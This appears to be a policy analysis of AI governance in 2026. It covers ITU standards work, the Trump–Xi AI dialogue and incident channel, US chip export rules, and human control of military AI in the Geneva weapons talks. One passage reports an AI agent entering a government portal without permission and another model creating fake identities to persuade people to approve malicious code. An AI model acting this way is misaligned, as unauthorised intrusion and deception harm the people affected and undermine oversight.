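The statement differs from Resolution 214 mainly in its explicit support for AI standards and its use of the word "secure". That 2022 resolution already covered efficient networks and training for poorer countries. The statement does not mention tests for dangerous abilities, reports of AI accidents or limits on what a developer may release. "Secure" could mean protecting a phone network's AI software from hackers, which is already part of the ITU's work.

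However, this compares a resolution with a press summary. The statement does not mention Resolution 214, so it does not show whether members revised the resolution, replaced it or put the new wording in another document. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the ITU posted the provisional Final Acts, which contain the conference's decisions, on 27 November but restricted them to authorised users. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed.

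For the same reason, it is unclear what members dropped. CircleID notes that the closing announcement did not explain how members settled the disputes over the internet and the Dubai treaty. It gives no account of failed proposals on AI either. A mention of security in the final text could be a compromise with countries that wanted a resolution on AI safety, or it could have been in everyone's draft from the start.

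### Whether writing the standards brings influence

Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's study group on security, complained at the July summit that Western executives no longer knew what the ITU was. He said his friends in China "have planned it, they have organized themselves". Stokel-Walker argues that China, unlike other countries, has recognised that standards bodies govern a technology when countries cannot agree on treaties.

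The evidence for the Chinese half of this claim is good. CAICT leads the evaluation work, the robotics group has Chinese leaders, and China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, opened a session at the summit in person. The Western half is less convincing. Taddei works for Broadcom, an American company, and Thales is helping to start the group on agents. Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft have executives on the new commission, though its members do no drafting. It may be fairer to say that Western companies attend the ITU when the subject affects their business and leave much of the work on testing models to others.

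Leading a group also does not prove that its leader has gained anything. There would be a gain only if a buyer chose a Chinese product, or turned down a foreign one, because of an ITU standard. Neither Taddei nor Stokel-Walker gives an example involving AI models. Examples would most likely be found in public purchasing in the countries that already adopt ITU standards as policy. If one such government asked every company bidding for a contract to supply results from the F.748.44 testing system, a Chinese company that had worked with CAICT for years might have them ready, while an American competitor would have to learn the procedure first. Philippe Metzger, secretary-general of the International Electrotechnical Commission, said at the summit that standards give companies access to markets.

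Sceptics can reply that this work does not matter if the leading developers ignore it. Customers who already want the best American model are unlikely to give it up because it lacks a score from a system they have not heard of. The tests may also become outdated quickly. F.748.44 took about nine months from registration to approval, long enough for a laboratory to replace its leading model. A general list of qualities will last longer than the questions used to test them, but it will resolve fewer disagreements.

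The two claims are about influence over different groups. Chinese institutions may well gain some influence over customers, mainly in developing countries and mainly through a head start in bidding, but they gain almost none over what OpenAI or Anthropic does before releasing a model. A norm between the United States and China depends on influence over the laboratories, so the sceptics are right on this point. American laboratories could change this by attending ITU meetings and proposing a test for dangerous abilities. But either government could still block the test, and their delegations, the best informed, would also be the most worried about what it might reveal.

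### One agency among many

One of the ITU's strengths is bringing together governments that have few other chances to question the companies building AI. With UNESCO and the UN's technology office, it also provides the staff support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Its 2025 summit and a related UN event drew more than 11,000 people from 169 countries. The turnout shows that people want to attend, but it is weak evidence that they do anything differently afterwards.

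The ITU's training is easier to judge. In 2025 it ran Japanese-funded workshops on AI technology and standards in India, Malaysia, Bhutan and Cambodia for 253 people from 16 countries. A course on AI governance began in Geneva that October with participants from 33 countries. In it, officials draft a five-year plan for their own government. A regulator who has taken such a course should be better able to question an American or Chinese company selling an AI system. The scale is small, and Bogdan-Martin told the ITU's governing council in March that she needed more money to keep up with demand.

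The ITU can also supply texts for others to use. It has published papers with other standards bodies on detecting deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images of people. A government can write an ITU standard into its law or its contracts, and WTO rules may give it a reason to do so for goods. The United States and China could also borrow a definition or a reporting format from an ITU text, without either having to admit that it had accepted the other's draft.

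This modest role fits the argument of *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. In 2023 the founders of OpenAI had proposed an international agency for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Guterres had supported the idea. Klein and Patrick replied that no single body could do the job. They expected a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping institutions with different members and purposes and none in charge of the others. Governments deal with climate change this way, through treaties, scientific panels, funds, UN agencies and smaller clubs.

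They gave three reasons for expecting the same with AI. Governments need to work on several problems at once, such as understanding the science, sharing the benefits and limiting military uses, and these require different skills. Some problems need every country to take part, while others may be solvable only by a small group. And a loose collection of bodies can start with voluntary texts instead of waiting years for a treaty.

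Events since 2024 have mostly matched their prediction of a regime complex. Governments have created the Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue, Pax Silica and WAICO, while the ITU and the ISO-IEC committee have carried on with standards. Lamanauskas's remark about binding frameworks is close to their third reason. But the prediction was fairly safe, because nearly any outcome other than a single world agency or no cooperation at all would have counted as a regime complex. Its accuracy is therefore little evidence of whether the arrangement works.

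Klein and Patrick acknowledged that overlapping bodies can duplicate each other's work and still leave gaps, because nobody has the authority to assign the neglected tasks. Rival powers can also take each question to whichever forum suits them, or found a new one, and they thought this especially likely between the United States and China. Both problems are now visible. Several organisations offer AI training to developing countries, and at least two families of international standards describe how to assess or manage AI systems. Yet no international body has the access, the staff and both governments' consent to test the most capable American and Chinese models for dangerous abilities. As far as their closing statement shows, the members in Doha did not ask the ITU to take on that role.

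## The leaders' meetings of 2026: a new dialogue and an incident channel

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the second meeting they committed in writing to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They needed no UN agency or treaty to do this, and neither commitment limits what a company may build. By mid-November the channel was still not working, and the two governments were quarrelling over chips again.

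### Beijing in May

Trump's state visit to China from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president since 2017. Before the visit, Fudan University in Shanghai described apparently American hopes that it would open a formal channel on AI and help avoid accidental conflicts. When reporters asked about a planned AI dialogue, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that the two sides were still discussing arrangements for the visit.

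Asked about AI at a daily briefing four days after Trump left, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had held constructive exchanges on the subject and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue. Xinhua's short report, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), mentions no date, agenda or lead ministry. The White House had published its list of results two days earlier, in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). That list opens with a promise of "strategic stability" and an invitation for Xi to visit Washington in the autumn.

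Assessments of the meeting differed. Fudan University (2026) thought it had helped to give AI a more pragmatic place in the two countries' strategic talks. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, pointed out that the presidents had discussed guardrails in Beijing but signed nothing, and that the American chips licensed for sale to China were still not moving in September.

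Stan was right about the paperwork, but officials did act on the spoken agreement. Asia Times (2026) reported that by July the risks of advanced models and the protection of intellectual property were set to top the September agenda. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race. The two economic teams met in New York the weekend before Xi's visit and discussed AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

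### Washington in September

In New York the officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The presidents' published agreement was more modest. The White House released it late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese State Council posted its version the next day as the seventh of eight points. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the same eight points.

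| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese State Council text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
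| Incident channel | An agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | An agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of AI | No mention |

The two texts are so alike that officials must have worked from a common draft. That makes them a firmer result than the Geneva readouts, in which each government mostly recorded its own complaints. But to "exchange views" is weaker than to share information, as officials had discussed in New York, and neither text mentions early warnings.

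The difference over dates is small. A meeting in late October would have met the American wording but not the Chinese, and a strict reader could take "by November" to mean before the month began. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) suggested that the American phrase referred to the meeting Trump and Xi were planning in Shenzhen. If so, the presidents' conversation might have counted as the next exchange, with no separate meeting of officials.

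Both texts call it the "next" exchange, which implies that the New York talks were the first. Press reports disagreed. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, while NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* said the first was still to come, in November. This is probably because the September session took place within the trade talks, and the November one would have been the first under the new name.

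#### "Super intelligence"

Trump wanted the new term because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. After the talks he wrote on social media that Xi, like almost everyone else, "seemed to like" it. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the Chinese foreign ministry said it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", which did not oblige China to use the term.

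The disagreement does no harm while Washington uses "super intelligence" for all AI. It could matter if officials define an "SI incident". Most researchers use the term for systems that far exceed human ability, which would exclude an ordinary program that broke into a bank's computers. A sentence saying that the two terms cover the same systems would solve the problem, but neither published text includes one.

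#### What each side expected of the dialogue

Before the summit, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and so did China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi was a little more forthcoming, telling Trump that the two sides could keep exchanging views and together guard against the misuse of AI. He also said AI must always remain under human control.

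Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Kratsios, who had objected to global governance, then wrote that the new dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift" toward it.

In both capitals, people suspected that calls for caution would help the other side. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had argued in September that companies should slow the development of the most advanced systems and that this would require cooperation with China. Trump dismissed fears that AI threatens human survival as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese officials and state media accused Amodei of spreading fear to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). An agreement to limit development would have had to overcome both suspicions, while an emergency line leaves each country free to build what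 it likes.

### How an incident channel would have to work

An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal in June, and another case emerged in August. An Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had to work out whether it was seeing an accident or an American attack. A message from Washington might have helped if the two governments had already settled some practical questions.

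#### What counts as an incident

In September, neither the White House nor the State Council defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be to require an alert, or what each side would then have to tell the other. According to Stan, the Americans had proposed in New York that the alerts cover AI incidents that threatened national security.

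That threshold would keep trivial reports off the line, but officials would have to judge the consequences before anyone knew them. An agent reading harmless files on a ministry's server may look unimportant until it finds a password. The governments could instead list particular events, as the American and Soviet navies listed manoeuvres. For example, they might agree to report any agent that enters a government network or a power company's control system without permission, whatever it does there.

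A list would still leave hard cases. Suppose a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese open-weight model and uses it against an American hospital. Beijing may not know about the attack and would probably deny any duty to report it, although Washington might badly want the developer's help. Xi's remark about guarding against malicious use suggests China might discuss such cases, but neither government has said publicly that the channel covers them.

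#### Who calls whom

Bessent and He Lifeng, who led the September talks, are the obvious people to settle the arrangements. They are less suitable to answer incident calls, because both also run trade negotiations and neither has engineers who could stop an AI agent.

A better arrangement would have an office in each capital that is open all night, with staff who can reach the companies. In Washington this might be the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, or a cyber security agency. In Beijing it might be the Cyberspace Administration or the industry ministry. The choice matters after years of unanswered calls between the two militaries, but neither government has publicly named an office.

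The status of the office matters too. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares Beijing's approach to the 2024 talks with its approach to climate talks, which it treated partly as technical work and partly as a pillar of the wider relationship. Beijing suspended the climate talks along with military talks in August 2022. If it views the incident channel the same way, it might close the channel during a political crisis, when a mistaken accusation would be most dangerous.

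Officials may also have two lines to choose between. In September the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes this as a second result of the summit. A runaway agent in a naval base's computers could fall under either the AI channel or the military one. Officials would have to decide in advance which line to use, or send the same message on both.

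#### How fast, and how much to tell

No public text sets a time limit for giving notice. An agent can copy files in minutes, so a useful first notice would have to go out before anyone could explain what had happened. Officials might report only that an American agent was active at certain internet addresses, that its developer was trying to stop it and that more information would follow. They would need advance permission to send such an incomplete message; otherwise ministers and lawyers would spend hours checking it.

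The sender could leave out how the model works and what else it can do. Deciding what to say about the software flaw that let the agent in would be harder. The victim needs to know about the flaw to fix it, but the same flaw may exist in thousands of other systems, and the sender's own intelligence agencies may be using it. The victim also has secrets to protect. If Beijing reported an agent inside a sensitive network, it would reveal what its monitors can detect, so it might prefer to say nothing.

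The government receiving a notice would also have to decide whether to believe it, because an attacker could pass off a deliberate operation as an accident. The government could check part of the notice. For example, if Washington said the developer had shut the agent down, the traffic should soon stop. That would not prove the intrusion was accidental, but a record of accurate notices over several small incidents would give Beijing some reason to trust the next one.

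Of these points, the two governments have publicly settled only that there will be a channel between them for AI incidents. According to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*, Bessent said in November that both sides would discuss communication protocols at AI talks around the Shenzhen summit. They had evidently not agreed on the protocols by then.

#### Who should be talking between emergencies

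Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the dialogue could set up a "crisis management mechanism", in which the governments would define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity and the theft of models. A Brookings Institution article that discusses his idea describes it as too much to expect in the next phase. It recommends frequent contact between technical experts in the main government agencies, without an exchange of concessions.

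The modest version would probably help the incident channel more. Experts who met every month or two could agree on the format of a notice and practise sending one about an invented case, and they would know the sender when a real notice arrived. Triolo's red lines would require each government to accept limits on its own cyber operations, which neither has offered to do.

### From Bessent's speech to the chip rule

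On 10 November Bessent described what he expected from Shenzhen, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. He expected one exchange on testing models before release and another on keeping human judgement "firmly in command" of the technology, and he confirmed the plan for direct alerts. He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

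Bessent's agenda went further than the September texts, which do not mention testing, but he was telling an American audience what he expected. Three people briefed on the preparations confirmed to reporters that the two sides had planned further AI discussions covering safeguards against misuse around the summit.

Six days later, as Trump set off for Asia, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions on AI chips. Washington already controlled direct sales of the most powerful chips to China, but a Chinese developer could rent computing power from a data centre in, for example, Malaysia and train its model on American chips that never entered China. The new rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the restrictions through such "remote computing arrangements", according to a department statement quoted in The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips*.

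*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the rule restricts American exports to data centres that supply "significant volumes" of computing power to companies based in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia. The rule also requires an American licence for the most advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion to China. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) adds that the rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. The rule also repeals a Biden-era worldwide licensing rule that the department stopped enforcing in 2025.

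The rule's effect depends heavily on how strictly officials apply it, because it gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards, according to *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would be renting nearly a third of its advanced computing power abroad, and that another 7% would come from smuggled chips. Investors took the rule seriously. Shares in Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, fell by 6.8% the next day, while those of China's largest chipmaker rose by as much as 9%.

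Domestic politics explains some of the timing. Lutnick was under pressure over reports that his department had ignored smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier in a scandal that drew attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that American investigators had been examining since 2024. Bessent had challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room that month. The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. If so, the Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue with China, also helped to write the restriction that Beijing most resented.

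Beijing objected. Guo Jiakun accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and said the rule "runs counter to the consensus reached between the two sides". He was probably referring to an unwritten bargain, described by NDTV Profit, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals. American officials had complained that Chinese shipments of rare-earth magnets were too small and too slow. Each government could therefore accuse the other of breaking the bargain first, and there was no written text to settle the dispute.

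### The quarrel over copied models

Chinese access to American models caused a second dispute. Before the May visit, Kratsios wrote a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The FBI and other agencies made a similar charge in September, two weeks before Xi arrived. Intellectual property was expected to be on that summit's agenda, but the presidents' agreed wording on AI does not mention it.

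Beijing had little reason to accept such wording. A promise to stop copying would imply that its companies had been doing it, which several of them deny, and Washington was not offering to relax the chip controls in return. The two disputes also reinforce each other. A developer with less computing power has more reason to learn from a stronger model's answers, so the November rule may increase the copying that Washington complains about.

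The quarrel could also hinder Bessent's exchange on testing. An examiner tests a model by sending it thousands of questions and keeping the answers, which is much the same as what a company does to copy one. American laboratories therefore have another reason to be wary of Chinese testers, even for an honest safety check. The two sides could avoid this problem by exchanging test methods and running them only on their own countries' models, though each would then have to take the other's results on trust.

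### Shenzhen in November

The summit went ahead despite the rule. Xi met Trump at the airport on 18 November, which Chinese leaders rarely do for a visitor, and the two men talked at a state guesthouse the following afternoon. According to the Chinese readout, as reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, they promised to cooperate more on AI and drug control and to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The newspaper found no major breakthrough.

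Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but its account describes no safety mechanism agreed by the leaders.

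It is unclear whether officials held the promised November exchange as a separate meeting and, if they did, who attended and whether it produced anything. Plans described before the summit do not show that it took place. Both governments could claim to have kept the September promise because the presidents discussed AI. But a conversation between presidents is a poor substitute for the meeting Bessent had described, because neither man could compare methods for testing a model or agree on the format of an incident notice.

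Trump also told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. This is consistent with his call for cooperation with Xi, because an arrangement between two governments is not a global rule. Kratsios had drawn the same distinction in September. Trump can accept a direct line to Beijing, and perhaps an exchange of testing methods, while refusing any body that gives other countries a say over American companies.

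His position is therefore consistent, but it leaves little room for any limits, since he was also reluctant to add guardrails at home. In Shenzhen he was milder than when he talked of a conspiracy, and acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. But nothing in the reports of his speech suggests that he wanted China's agreement on how to manage them.

Beijing's behaviour that week is more encouraging for the dialogue. It had cancelled military and climate talks after earlier quarrels, but this time it promised to cooperate on AI even while threatening countermeasures over the chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought China needed to stop a spiral of export controls and saw Trump as its "best option" for doing so. If she is right, the AI talks survived mainly because Xi wanted to protect his relationship with Trump, and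 they might not survive a falling-out between the two.

### The road to Miami

Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit of large economies, which Trump is hosting at his Doral resort in Miami. Both confirmed the plan in September, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. The group seems unlikely to write rules for AI, since the United States has asked G20 members not to govern the technology. But the two presidents could use their meeting to name the offices that will run the incident channel, or to set a date for the next round of talks.

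Trade may take up most of their time. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, and the wider trade truce lasts only until January. Garcia Herrero advised Xi's officials to "negotiate night and day" before Miami with the friendlier members of Trump's team. Bessent is presumably one of them, and he would also have to find time to finish the incident channel.

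## Human control of military AI: the Shenzhen understanding and the arms talks

On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had reached an understanding on military AI, which he ranked among the trip's main achievements. In a speech ten days earlier, he had said he expected officials only to exchange practices for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Geneva that week, governments were arguing over whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the United States opposed binding rules.

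### What Bessent said and what appeared in writing

Bessent described the understanding in three ways during the interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

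These are three different promises. The first covers every military decision, including routine ones such as which lorry carries ammunition. The second applies only to major actions but seems to require human direction until they end. The third requires a person only at the start. Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, led with human involvement in military decisions generally, while Bloomberg's report, published in Mint as *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, led with the narrower promise about major actions.

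The Chinese account is more general. Xinhua reported that Xi spoke of guarding against AI risks and keeping AI under human control. It did not mention weapons, though he may have had them in mind. It also presented this as Xi's own remark, not as something the two sides had agreed.

The White House had not released a readout when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared on 20 November. The White House published a fact sheet that day, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026), but news reports still relied on Bessent's interview and mentioned no written text containing the agreement. Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* noted that Bessent had not made clear whether the two sides had put anything in writing. According to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (2026),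 The Epoch Times asked the White House about the agreement and had no reply by publication. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* later found that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

On 19 November Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, published a declaration that nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. STL.News' *Trump Reveals China Summit Results and AI Plans* (2026) lists the declaration's other main commitments, which concern UN reform, energy and international courts. The list does not mention military AI, which may be because a sentence on it would have needed Putin's consent too.

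UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* names the officials who joined Trump and Xi at their meeting, including the American secretary of state, the Chinese foreign minister and Bessent. The list includes no defence minister or military officer from either country.

Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when they would take effect. A day earlier, he had told NBC that both men favoured at least some minimum limits. Asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. He was talking about AI in general, but the presidents seem unlikely to have defined a "major military action" if they left the broader subject undefined.

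Bessent had little reason to invent an agreement, but he may have reported a general remark by Xi as something more specific. Until Beijing confirms it, the understanding rests on one American official's account of a conversation, whereas the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons appeared in both governments' readouts.

### How the wording would apply to three weapons

#### Seconds to approve a target

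Suppose software combines phone records with drone video to propose buildings to bomb, and an officer has 20 seconds to accept or reject each one. The officer could approve up to 180 targets an hour. In 2024 an Israeli intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that he had spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender. The Israeli military replied that its analysts had to check every target independently.

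All three of Bessent's wordings would allow this, even for a "major" strike, because the officer is involved in each decision and the software never acts alone. But the laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate civilian harm (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Twenty seconds is very little time for either judgement. An officer who has seen the software get a hundred targets right will also tend to trust it on the next one.

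A stricter rule could require officers to see the evidence behind a proposal and have enough time to check it. Commanders could also record how often officers reject proposals, since an officer who never rejects one is probably not checking.

#### Missile defence on automatic

A warship's crew may have less than a minute to stop a missile that skims the sea. Since about 1980 American ships have carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself once the crew sets it to automatic. Chinese warships carry similar guns. Sailors can switch these guns off but do not approve each burst.

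Read literally, Bessent's first wording forbids firing the gun automatically, because nobody takes part in the decision to fire. Neither navy would accept that, so "involved" would have to include an earlier human act, such as setting the gun to automatic. But then a person would be involved in whatever a weapon does, even if they activated it days earlier. The other two wordings would probably allow the gun, since few people would call shooting down one missile a major action or the launch of an operation.

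The same act could have major consequences if the system made a mistake. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries working largely automatically shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A similar error against a Chinese aircraft near Taiwan could start a crisis that no commander had chosen. It is also unclear whether the understanding covers such systems. A News notes that not every autonomous weapon relies on AI. Many of these systems follow fixed rules about an object's speed and direction, and Bessent spoke only of SI.

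#### A drone swarm without its radio link

Suppose an air force sends 50 drones to destroy radar stations on an enemy's coast, and jamming cuts the link to their operator. The designers must have decided in advance whether the drones would then turn back, continue to the radars the operator had already picked, or search for anything that looks like a radar.

Bessent's third wording allows every one of these designs, because a person launched the attack. The first probably lets the drones finish attacking the chosen radars but not pick new ones, since no person would be involved in that choice. Under the second, the answer depends on what counts as "major". An attack on another country's radars could start a war, so most officials would call it major. Fifty drones sent against supply lorries in the third year of a war might be routine. The two governments might well disagree on whether to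 define the word by the number of weapons, the expected deaths, the type of target or the risk of escalation. A swarm on a routine mission could also come across something much more important after its operator had lost the ability to recall it.

The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft to ensure that the weapons would not choose new targets if communications failed. The directive still allowed weapons meant to choose their own targets, provided senior officials approved them. Armies have a strong reason to want such weapons, because an enemy with a good jammer can easily defeat drones that return to base whenever they lose contact.

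### What each government would ban

Both governments have defined the autonomous weapons they consider unacceptable, and both definitions are narrow. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It permits these weapons but requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate varies with the weapon and the circumstances. In a paper for the weapons talks that year, the United States and several allies proposed banning only weapons that would already violate the laws of war, such as those designed to attack civilians.

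China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones in a 2022 paper. It listed five features of an unacceptable weapon:

- It is lethal.
- It operates without human control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of the circumstances or the target.
- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

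According to the same paper, an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as people can control it and suspend it at any time. If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want, since such a weapon would endanger the army's own soldiers. In 2018 China had said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them.

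Neither definition would clearly prohibit any of the three weapons above. The swarm comes closest to meeting China's definition, because nobody can stop it after the link fails, but it looks for particular targets and does not learn new abilities.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a broader prohibition. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest. This rule would prohibit an autonomous swarm that hunts infantry but could let a naval gun that fires at missiles stay in service.

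The American military is preparing to use more autonomy. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, Frudd reports. In June Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills to preserve human accountability in defence systems and protect soldiers' skills as the armed forces adopt AI. Congress has not passed either. Such a law could bind American commanders, unlike an unwritten understanding between presidents.

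### The REAIM summits and the American declaration

Since 2023 governments have discussed a wider range of military uses of AI, including intelligence and planning, at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first, in The Hague in February 2023. The United States and China both endorsed its Call to Action, a political declaration supporting responsible use and human accountability. Critics complained that the declaration set no limits on particular weapons.

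The two countries have not endorsed the same REAIM text since. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, supported a more detailed Blueprint for Action, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and the United States and China did not. The summits may help smaller militaries write their own policies, but they no longer have the support of the two governments whose agreement would matter most.

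At the Hague summit, the United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. In the final version of November 2023, governments promise to review whether their systems comply with the law, to have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and to train operators. They also promise to test the systems throughout their service life and to be able to deactivate any that behave in unintended ways. To meet that last promise, the builders of a drone swarm might add a timer that shuts the drones down after they lose contact.

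More than 50 countries, most of them American partners, had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China had not. It bans no weapons and provides for no inspections. Chinese commanders could adopt most of its procedures without revealing what their weapons can do, but Beijing is unlikely to sign a text that Washington wrote.

### The treaty talks in Geneva

The main talks on a possible treaty take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose 128 members include the United States and China. Its protocols ban or restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and in 2019 they agreed on principles under which humans remain responsible for using them.

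Members decide by consensus, so one country can block any text, even a new protocol that the other 127 want. Without rejecting the whole idea, it can insist on a weaker verb or dispute the procedure until the meeting runs out of time. In November 2026, a procedural disagreement kept the members from reviewing how well countries were carrying out the existing convention, according to A News.

Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that Russia and the United States were among the countries that resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons at the previous review conference, in 2021. The American delegation preferred a non-binding text clarifying what existing law requires. Members sent the subject back to a group of government experts, and the Swiss delegation complained that some countries were misusing the consensus rule.

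The 2026 conference lasted five days and ended early on 21 November, the day after Bessent's interview. By then the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among the countries opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

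Khaama Press does not place China on either side. China has previously said it would support a binding instrument once conditions were ripe, which commits it to little while the United States and Russia are opposed. China abstained when the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. The United States voted for that resolution under Biden but against a later one in November 2025 under Trump.

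Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that members agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations in Geneva objected to the word "negotiate". The experts have two years to develop it and may recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", and members had never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons. But Guterres had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026, and a single government can still insist in 2028 that the text be non-binding.

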